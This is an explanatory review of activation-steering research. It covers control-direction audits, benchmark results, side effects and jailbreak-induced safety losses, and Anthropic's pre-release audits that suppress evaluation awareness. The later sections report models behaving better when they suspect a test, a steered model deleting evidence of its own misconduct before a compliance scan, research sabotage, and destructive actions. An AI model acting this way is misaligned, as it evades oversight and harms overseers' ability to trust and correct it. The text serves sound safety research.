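Luo and colleagues fixed the pass marks, the number of control directions and the rules for access to the test data before they saw the results. They measured, in log-odds, how far steering shifted the model's preference from the sycophantic answer towards the truthful one on each of 128 questions. To pass, the vector had to beat each family of controls on both the average effect and the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects. The second measure is a near-worst case, used to check whether steering does harm on some questions even when the average is good.

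The comparison is fair only if every direction disturbs the model by the same amount. Giving all the vectors the same length doesn't ensure this, because later layers may react strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. The team instead matched the directions by KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

The KL divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and steering changes these to 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It is zero if steering doesn't change the probabilities.

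For each direction, the team searched for a steering strength that gave a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on prompts unrelated to sycophancy. They did not use the sycophancy scores in this search, so they could not favour one direction by tuning its strength to improve its score.

The tested vector then faced 320 control directions from each of three families:

- **Isotropic:** directions drawn at random from the whole activation space.
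- **Main subspace:** random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised:** vectors built from the same pairs, with a coin toss for each pair to decide which reply counts as positive.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B controls match or beat the vector, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1). The team required a p-value below 1% after correcting for three comparisons, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three. With 100 controls, the corrected p-value is 3/101, or 3%, even if no control matches or beats the vector, so no vector could pass. With 320 controls, it falls to 3/321, or 0.93%.

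### A large effect that failed

On Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the vector raised the score by an average of 4.23, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the truthful answer by about 69.

| Control family | Controls with a larger average effect | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 2.35 | 0% |
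| Main subspace | 0 of 320 | 3.84 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4 of 320 | 4.12 | 25.3% |

The four sign-randomised controls give a p-value of 5/321, or 1.56%, which would pass the common 5% standard but exceeds the 1% limit the team had set. The vector failed more clearly on the near-worst case, where steering moved the model 1.5 towards the sycophantic answer. It failed this measure against all three families.

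The isotropic controls had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the tested vector's, so merely disturbing the model made it somewhat less sycophantic in this test.

### Why random directions are easy to beat

The last column of the table explains much of the difference between the families. It uses the cosine, the measure of similarity that Bhandari and Wade applied to old and new steering vectors:

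cos(v, w) = v · w / (|v| |w|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The toy politeness vector (0, 2, −2) has a cosine of 0.63 with (1, 2, 0), which is their dot product, 4, divided by the product of their lengths, 2.83 and 2.24.

In three dimensions, a quarter of all random directions have a cosine of at least 0.5 with any given vector. Such directions become extremely rare as the number of dimensions, n, grows, because the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√n. Qwen3-14B's activations have about 5,000 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.014 and a cosine of 0.5 is about 35 standard deviations from the mean. The isotropic controls were therefore all nearly perpendicular to the tested vector and had almost none of its features, even accidental ones such as making "No" more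 likely. A vector can outperform controls like these because of an accidental feature alone.

Many developers rely on random vectors as a control. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), for example, steered a model towards using analogies. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect, so the paper concluded that the effect was intrinsic to its vector. But random directions sometimes do change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction used as a control shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some models drifted noticeably towards English under random steering. A developer therefore needs to test many random directions to learn how a model reacts to being disturbed.

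Sign-randomised controls have the opposite weakness, because they can closely resemble the vector they are supposed to test. Suppose all 100 pairs give the same difference, d. If the coin tosses leave 55 pairs as they were and reverse 45, the average is 0.1d, which points in the same direction as the original vector. Scaling the control up to match the original's disturbance then makes it a copy of the tested vector.

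Real pairs also differ in ways they don't share, which makes the resemblance weaker. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is roughly

A = (typical length of d along the average direction) / (typical length of d)

where "typical" means the root mean square. If each difference has length 5 and extends 3 along the average direction, A is 0.6. For the audited vector, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Adding more pairs does not reduce it. By coincidence, 0.577 is also the standard deviation for random directions in three dimensions, so these controls resembled the vector about as often as if the model's activations had only three numbers.

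The four controls that outperformed the vector had cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Because these controls were nearly the same as the vector and did only slightly better, their results are weak evidence against it. The p-value can still be valid, but only if either reply in a pair could equally well have counted as positive when the concept made no difference.

Luo and colleagues also plotted the effect of all 960 controls against their cosines with the tested vector. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the tested vector's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%. Reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90. The direction of steering matters, so general disruption can't explain the whole effect, but many other directions produce most of it.

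Raj (2026) ran a broader test in *How Far Can You Steer?* and reached a more favourable conclusion. Across four models and seven behaviours, 109 fixed steering settings raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls all had average effects close to zero. However, the label-shuffled controls would be expected to average near zero even if many of them resembled the steering vector, because about as many would point the opposite way. Raj used only 20 controls per family at each setting and treated the comparisons with individual controls as descriptive. Raj also notes that an effect specific to one direction doesn't make that direction the model's only representation of the behaviour.

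### Whether any vector can pass

A failed audit means little if no vector could have passed it, so Luo and colleagues also tried vectors with more obvious effects. One makes a model continue English text in French, and the other makes text less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 controls per family.

| Model | French | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Passed | Failed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Passed | Passed |

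So a steering vector can pass the audit, including its near-worst-case measure. But the sign-randomised controls in this test always reversed exactly half the pairs in each block of 16. In the example of 100 identical pairs, reversing exactly half would cancel d completely. These controls may therefore have resembled the tested vectors less than the main audit's controls did, and so been easier to beat.

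The coin toss gives the two replies in a pair an equal chance of counting as positive. None of the three passes held when the team allowed a slight bias (Γ = 1.10), which by the usual definition permits odds of 1.1 to 1, or about 52.4% against 47.6%. The calculation assumes the least favourable bias, so it shows that the passes depend on the pairs being almost perfectly balanced, not that they were wrong.

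A further experiment shows that the audit can miss a real effect. The team constructed directions with a known alignment to the gradient, the direction in which a small push raises the score fastest. In a version of the audit with 100 controls per family and a looser pass mark, directions with an alignment of 0.20 passed and those with 0.15 did not. The anti-sycophancy vector's alignment was 0.154, so a direction built to have a similar effect could fail to stand out from the controls.

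That experiment covered only the average effect. Nobody has measured how often a good vector would fail the near-worst-case measure, and a vector must pass every part of the audit to pass overall. Because the vector failed on Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues could not establish the claim they tested, but the vector may still have an effect, and that effect may still be related to sycophancy.

### Correcting users or contradicting them

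A more informative test of why the vector worked used 64 facts. The team wrote two prompts for each, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. Making the model more truthful or more likely to contradict users should help when the user is wrong, but only making it more likely to contradict users should do harm when the user is right.

They scored each of two models in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as one would expect if steering had simply made the model more likely to disagree. The exception was Qwen3-14B when it chose between complete answers. Even there, the number of correct choices when the user was wrong fell from 51 to 50 out of 64, so the higher score did not lead to more correct choices.

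The results for the written answers were different. Three people rated 1,368 responses and almost always agreed. When the user was mistaken, steering raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers by 17 percentage points, and it caused no significant loss when the user was right. Qwen's share rose by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

The team had also planned to have another language model, Gemma 3 27B, rate nearly 250,000 responses, most of them from control directions. They first compared its ratings with human ones using macro-F1, which scores each category for missed and mistaken labels and averages the scores. Gemma scored 0.562 overall, far below the required 0.80, and zero on one category. The team therefore treated its ratings as exploratory, so it remains unknown whether the controls would have improved DeepSeek's written answers just as much. Automatic judges can do better,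 since a panel of three that Gao and colleagues used for other steering experiments agreed closely with human raters on 180 responses.

### Directions the model does not normally use

Even a vector that follows the right concept may work through a part of the network that the model doesn't use for that concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then computes

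y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input. The network passes it through h₃, while h₁ has no influence on the output and h₂ is always zero.

Researchers often test a direction by patching, which means replacing the part of an activation that lies along the direction with the corresponding part from another input. Suppose the input is 1, the other input is 5, and the direction is an equal mix of h₁ and h₂. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, so the patch works perfectly even though it leaves h₃ unchanged. It works because the two inputs differ in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and patching along the direction turns that difference into a change in h₂, which is normally inactive.

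Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. Patching one direction inside a feed-forward block cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the block's entire activation did not cut it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main activations between layers barely changed under the same treatment, from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

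Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can also reject a good direction. In the tiny network, h₃ is clearly the right direction, but removing the part of it that can't affect the output and patching along the remainder gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. Scaling the remainder back to length one restores the output to 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. The test rejects both directions at the reduced length and accepts both at full length, so it can't separate them in this network and the objection holds either way. In GPT-2, the test did separate the two directions.

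Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspicious patch changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that a model often spreads a signal over several components, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion", since Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real facts about how networks represent information.

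Steering the tiny network by adding (0, 1, 0) to its activations raises the output by 2, although h₂ is zero for every input. Adding (0, 0, 2) or (5, 1, 0) also raises it by 2, so testing the output can't show which of the three vectors matches what the network normally does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for small steering strengths in full-sized models. They also built vectors for five traits using two methods. In one case the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but the difference in the model's measured behaviour was negligible. Such a comparison is convincing only if each vector clearly changes behaviour, because two vectors with very little effect would also produce similar behaviour.

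### What a benchmark certifies

Researchers can test claims about a model's internals more directly when they know what the model should be computing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. One half tests methods for finding the components a model needs for a task. The other half, closer to steering, tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

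Adding the last digits in the sum 17 + 25 carries a one, but in 30 + 47 it does not. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activation from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The benchmark counts how often the model gives the predicted answer over many such swaps.

Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction, or a small group of them, to make the swaps work, did best overall. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features, did no better than the individual numbers in the activations. No method convincingly found the carried digit. The highest score was 65%, on Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition on the same benchmark, where methods that could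 find non-linear features did substantially better at locating variables.

Makelov and colleagues used the benchmark's winning method to find their misleading direction. The two results are compatible because most of the benchmark's tests use the main activations between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider such directions less likely. A successful swap is not enough by itself, because swapping the entire activation copies everything at once and gave the predicted answer up to 100% of the time on some tasks. The benchmark therefore includes swaps in which two variables should have different effects, and a method has to separate them.

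A good score on MIB shows that a method can locate specified variables in models of up to 8 billion parameters, on short tasks that the models answer correctly. It doesn't validate any particular steering vector found with that method, and it doesn't cover concepts such as honesty, for which nobody can write down the steps the model is supposed to follow.

### When the reason matters

A company that wants replies in French needs a vector that reliably produces French. It can check the language of each reply, so it has little use for an explanation of how the vector works. It should still check for side effects and compare the vector with a simple instruction in the prompt. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested interventions on four models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the interventions often made the text less coherent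 and did worse than prompting.

The reason a steering vector works matters when a developer relies on it in untested conditions. If a vector raises multiple-choice scores by making the model select the letter C, it will stop working when someone reorders the answers. A vector that makes the model contradict users can look like it makes the model truthful, but it will fail when a user is right. A developer who argues that a model is safe because steering makes it honest therefore needs evidence from cases where honesty would lead to different answers than the vector's other likely effects, such as contradicting users.

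To show that a vector works because it represents honesty, the developer doesn't have to prove that it is the model's only representation of honesty, which behaviour can't prove anyway. The developer can list other plausible explanations and test each one by reassigning the answer letters, writing a matching prompt in which the user is right, and building a control vector from pairs that share the suspected incidental feature with the original pairs but not the concept of honesty. If a vector built only from "No" and "Yes" replies reduces sycophancy just as much, the developer should stop calling the original an honesty vector.

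## Steering at one fixed setting: side effects and changed prompts

A developer who deploys a steering vector normally has to use the same layer and strength for all users. Even a vector that represents the right concept may be too weak for some requests and strong enough to spoil the answers to others. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured both problems, mostly on small open models.

### What developers have disclosed

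Developers have disclosed few uses of steering in products. The best-known example is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this was a research demo that stayed online for only 24 hours in May 2024.

The other public examples are mostly tools for experimenting. Goodfire offers developers Auto Steer, which turns a description of a behaviour into changes to a model's activations. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model whose users can add or suppress concepts while it runs. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes a similar tool hosted by the company Ramp. Unlike Google's probes in Gemini, none of these is a safeguard in a widely used chatbot. Companies may also use steering without announcing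 it.

### One strength, three gates

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose each steering strength once, on calibration data, and kept it for every later test, a constraint that a product would also face.

Freezing the strength matters because changing it can change the kind of effect, not just its size. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector trained to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Ordinary vectors, which aren't trained to do this, may be more consistent, but we can't assume that a test result at one strength holds at another.

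Ding and colleagues published scores for four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and four ways of building a vector. The scores cover eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Every question had two answers, and the main score is the average probability the model assigns to the intended one, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

A steering setup has to pass three gates:

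- Control: the score is at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's, accuracy rises by at least five percentage points, and the effect is similar across questions.
- Ability: average accuracy on four general tests, such as reading comprehension, falls by no more than two points.
- Retention: under every changed condition, the score is at least 80% of its value on ordinary prompts.

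The complete gate results cover only refusal and two methods. The averaging method steers along the mean difference between paired activations, as in the earlier examples. The classifier method trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and steers along its weights.

| Model | Method | Score, unsteered → steered | Change in ability (points) | Lowest retention | Lowest retention without Base64 |
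|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Averaging | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.50 | 66% | 82% |
| Llama-2 7B | Classifier | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.25 | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2 13B | Averaging | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.50 | 64% | 89% |
| Llama-2 13B | Classifier | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.00 | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Averaging | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.75 | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifier | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.25 | 75% | 91% |
| Gemma 7B | Averaging | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.25 | 83% | 83% |
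| Gemma 7B | Classifier | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.25 | 72% | 86% |

All eight setups failed the control gate. Llama-2 7B started at 0.65, so it needed 0.80 to pass, but it reached only 0.77. Gemma started lower and improved more, but never reached 0.70. Based on the published scores, none of the 128 combinations of model, behaviour and method would have passed this gate. However, the team set the pass marks by inspecting development data, and another developer might reasonably choose easier ones.

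The averaging method passed the ability gate on all four models, and the classifier method failed it on all four. The formal rule selects the strength that maximises control, regardless of the effect on ability, so the classifier method might have passed at a lower strength.

### When the prompt changes

For the retention gate, the team changed the prompts in five ways. They gave the model a role, told it to follow a fixed stance, relabelled the answers from A and B to 1 and 2, translated the questions into Chinese, or encoded the questions in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. In a sixth test, they kept the original prompts and rebuilt the vector from a tenth of the examples.

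The role prompt described an independent body assessing whether steering vectors could influence the model. On Llama-2 7B, this lowered the averaging method's score on hallucination from 0.78 to 0.67. (The 0.78 may be a copying error, since the tables list identical scores for hallucination and for accepting correction on this model.) Role prompts didn't always weaken steering, as the refusal score on Llama-2 13B rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

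Only one of the eight setups passed the retention gate, but seven would have passed without Base64. Scores on the Base64-encoded questions were between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing would give. Models of this size probably couldn't read those questions, in which case we can learn little about steering from the test.

The gate also favours weak steering because it uses a ratio:

retention = steered score on changed prompts / steered score on ordinary prompts

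A model that falls to 0.50, the score expected from guessing, fails with 65% retention if it started at 0.77 but passes with 86% if it started at 0.58. The setup that passed, Gemma with the averaging method, had the lowest steered score of the eight and fell to 0.48 under Base64.

A setup can even pass after losing its whole improvement. When Ding and colleagues told Llama-2 7B to follow a fixed stance, its refusal score with the averaging method fell from 0.77 to 0.63. That counts as 82% retention, but it is below the 0.65 that the unsteered model scored on ordinary prompts. The published tables have no unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so it isn't clear whether steering stopped working or the new instruction lowered the score regardless of steering. Running the steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompts would distinguish these explanations.

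Average probabilities can also hide large changes in the answers. Relabelling the answers lowered Qwen's refusal score only from 0.66 to 0.61, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 56%, so many of its probabilities must have been just above one half. This failure would be expected if the vectors partly encoded an answer's letter, but the test doesn't establish that cause.

The benchmark is more useful as a model for a test procedure than as evidence of how well steering works today. Its models date from 2023 and 2024, and it has them choose between two answers, which is much simpler than writing a reply. The refusal accuracies on ordinary prompts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only 50 test questions, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

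### Side effects that ability tests miss

General tests of knowledge and reading cover only some of the ways steering can damage a model. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to reduce hallucination, reduce bias, or make the models answer harmful requests. They measured the results on 17 datasets, including effects on behaviours they had not meant to change, such as flattery, political views and moral judgement.

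Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √( Σ (steered score − original score)² / n )

where n is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring prevents gains from cancelling losses. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10.

Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other two models. The worst loss was 76%, on a social behaviour. A developer who checked only reasoning would have missed almost all of these side effects.

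Side effects also varied between models. Steering against hallucination made Gemma 2 2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning, so a developer can't assume that side effects found in one model hold for another. However, the measure counts harmless and even welcome changes as side effects. Part of the entanglement also comes from steering models to answer harmful requests, which no developer would do as a safeguard.

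### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

Side effects can be hard to find even in the behaviour closest to the target. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests often refuses similar but harmless ones, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026) tried to correct these unnecessary refusals in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, using five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters.

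They adapted the methods to protect useful refusals. For the averaging method, for example, the desired examples included refusals of harmful requests as well as helpful answers to harmless ones. They chose each strength to maximise the share of harmless requests the model answered minus the share of harmful requests it answered. They then tested 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts each, or 2,500 combinations.

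The table shows the averaging method. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score that a separate classifier gave the replies.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
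| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On plain harmful requests, most changes in safety were too small to distinguish from chance, but safety fell by 7 to 10 points in four cases. With jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. A team that tested only plain requests could have judged several of these setups successful and released them.

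Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason, based on a two-dimensional plot of the activations in which harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. Steering that pushes the model towards answering harmless requests would then also push it towards answering harmful requests with a jailbreak. This explanation is tentative because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the activations.

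Their rule for choosing the strength also used no jailbreaks, so it couldn't take this damage into account. A developer could add some jailbreaks to the calibration set and keep different ones for the final test. The result might still not hold for attacks invented later.

### Steering compared with an instruction

Developers can often change a model's behavior by prompting it. AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, compared ways of getting small Gemma models to work a given concept into their answers. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders did much worse.

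Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (*Mind the Performance Gap*, February 2026) found similar problems with Goodfire's Auto Steer, which selects features from a sparse autoencoder. They tried to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A language model rated each answer's coherence and fit to the style, both out of 5.

| | No change | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
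|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Style | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Style | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed style more than the prompt did, but the smaller model's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than with prompting. Steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four answers. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong. The prompts were also a weak baseline for style. They raised the larger model's style score by only 0.02, and a better-written instruction might have raised it more.

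Steering methods have improved since AxBench. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published a month later, used learned concept vectors to steer a 90-billion-parameter model, far larger than most models in these tests. Hewitt reports that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averaged ones while preserving the quality of the text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) found that steering with single neurons in open models works about as well as trained methods and requires no training. These are real advances in control, but the setups in Goyal and Daumé's study also looked safe because they gave good control on ordinary prompts.

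### What an average can hide

Suppose a vector is meant to make a model refuse certain requests, and a developer measures the probability of refusal on ten of them. The model refuses whenever the probability is above one half.

| Request | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.85 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
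| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.77 | +0.12 |

The average rises by 0.12, and the number of refusals rises from seven to eight. But steering had no effect on three requests and backfired on two, and the model now answers request 10, which it used to refuse. If request 10 is the most dangerous of the ten, the developer has made the model less safe.

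The averages in this example are the same as those for Llama-2 7B with the averaging method. The variance of the changes is 0.047, close to the 0.05 that Ding and colleagues appear to report for the spread between questions. Their results could therefore include a similar share of reversals, although other patterns of change could produce the same average and variance.

Sprejer and colleagues saw a related pattern in their style scores, which clustered at 1 and 5. This means steering usually either worked completely or had no effect, so an average near 3 described few of the answers.

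Developers can get some warning of this before deployment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2 7B and found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences from the training pairs point in similar directions. Developers can check this while building the vector. The check helps predict which behaviours are hard to steer, but finding the individual requests that go wrong still requires testing.

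A test report should give the share of inputs on which results improved, stayed the same and got worse, and identify the inputs on which they got worse. The number of inputs tested limits how small a share of worse results the test can rule out. If results get worse on none of 50 independent test questions, the true share of questions on which they would get worse could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

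### The case for steering

Steering adds almost no computation. Adding a vector to an activation in Qwen3-14B takes about 5,000 additions per token, compared with roughly 28 billion operations to run the model. Steering also requires little data. Goyal and Daumé used 256 training examples. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt their vectors from a tenth of their original examples, refusal scores stayed within 4% of their earlier values for the averaging and classifier methods, and within 7% for the other two methods.

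Steering is also easy to undo, because setting the strength to zero immediately restores the original model. This makes it useful as a temporary fix while a developer prepares a better one through training. Developers can also vary the strength between users or tasks, but each setting then needs its own tests.

Conditional steering is the best way to limit side effects. It changes the activations only when there is a reason to, such as when a probe flags a request. The classifier method lowered Llama-2 7B's general ability by 11.25 points. If a probe triggered it on 5% of harmless requests, and those requests suffered the same damage, the average loss would be about 0.6 points, well within the limit of two. However, steering would then depend on the probe, and a probe with 80% recall would leave one harmful request in five unsteered.

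Other methods build the condition into the steering rule. AlphaSteer, which Sprejer and colleagues describe as preserving a model's usefulness on harmless prompts, restricts steering so that it has little effect on their activations. A simple rule of this kind is

h′ = h + α(u · h)v

where the developer chooses u so that u · h is close to zero for harmless requests. With u = (0, 0, 1), a harmless activation of (1, 2, 0) doesn't change at all, while (2, 1, 1.5) moves by 1.5αv. But if a jailbreak shifts the harmful request to (2, 1, 0), the rule leaves that alone too. The overlap that Goyal and Daumé saw between disguised and harmless requests is therefore a problem for conditional methods as well.

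In the tests by Siu and colleagues, a conditional method reduced one kind of hallucination in Gemma 2 2B by 54.5%, but in Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering against hallucination left the model partly jailbroken and far more biased. Tests need to cover the condition and the vector together, because the requests that trigger steering are not a random sample, and the vector may affect them differently from other requests.

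## Why tests of behaviour are not enough: steering in pre-release audits

Developers also use steering in safety tests, on versions of a model that users never see. Before a release, Anthropic tests a model in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Many of these are artificial, and a model that recognises one as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Anthropic uses steering to suppress it and measures whether the model then behaves worse. The results show how much uncertainty can remain after a good score on a behavioural test. Tests of probes and steering vectors in products have the same weakness.

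### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an early audit of this kind. As training went on, the model remarked more often that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic compared activations from an early version and the final one, using a sparse autoencoder to split them into features. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety had grown noticeably stronger on the test scenarios.

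To test whether such features affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were features, including the four above and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" paired with "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic applied the steering at every token and chose its strength by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't garble the text.

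The main test had 100 scenarios in which the model, working as an agent, has an incentive to misbehave. In one, it can delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan.

| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
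| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The 8–9% is the highest figure among the 14 vectors, and most gave between 0% and 5%. All 14 made the model mention tests less often. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced these mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains only part of the model's improvement over its predecessors, since even the steered model did no worse than Sonnet 4. That comparison is imprecise on the temptation scenarios, where eight misaligned actions in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, a range that includes Sonnet 4's 11%. The sabotage test is better evidence of a real improvement because the gap is wide.

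### What the steering changed

A model that stops mentioning its suspicion that it is being tested may still act on it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of a later model, reports that steering reduced such remarks but generally had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. The drop in remarks about tests is therefore weak evidence that the steering worked as Anthropic intended.

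The random-feature controls make it less likely that any strong push would cause misbehaviour, but ten is a small number, and a vector can easily have a larger effect than random directions, as the SteerCheck audit showed. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic built its control vectors from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The way these controls are made is closer to how the tested vectors are made. Steering against vectors for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to do harm. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

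A vector can also cause misbehaviour without changing what the model believes about tests. In the compliance-scan scenario, the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without first reasoning about whether it should. When the model misbehaves without steering, it usually does reason about this first, so the vector may have cut its deliberation short. Steering had this effect in experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, where vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

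Anthropic also looked for the features' influence without steering. In 1,000 answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the features weakly predicted which answers were misaligned, even among those that did not mention a test. They accounted for only a small part of the variation.

Thezvi's review raises the possibility that suspicion of a test is also part of how a model recognises misuse. In that case the suspicion would protect real users too, and suppressing it would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Steering the model during real work would help to settle this. In recordings of Mythos Preview being used for coding inside Anthropic, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed internal signs of evaluation awareness. If the vector caused as much misbehaviour during such work as in the tests, it would probably be doing something other than removing suspicion of a test.

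### Models can notice steering

A model may be able to tell from the steering itself that someone is testing it. A 2026 forum post describes an experiment that steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector for a word such as "garlic". The experimenter told the model that half the trials involved an injected thought, began its reply with a claim to have detected one, and let the model complete the reply by naming the word. The model named the correct word in 31.6% of trials on average.

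The rate depended heavily on the word. For "garlic", the model named the word more than 90% of the time at nearly every setting that clearly changed its writing. For "silk", one setting had a strong effect on the writing but the model never named the word. Another model, Qwen3 32B, was right only once in 14,040 trials, although the steering also had little effect on its writing. The author tested only three words and gave the models a heavy hint, so these rates don't show how often a model would notice steering unprompted.

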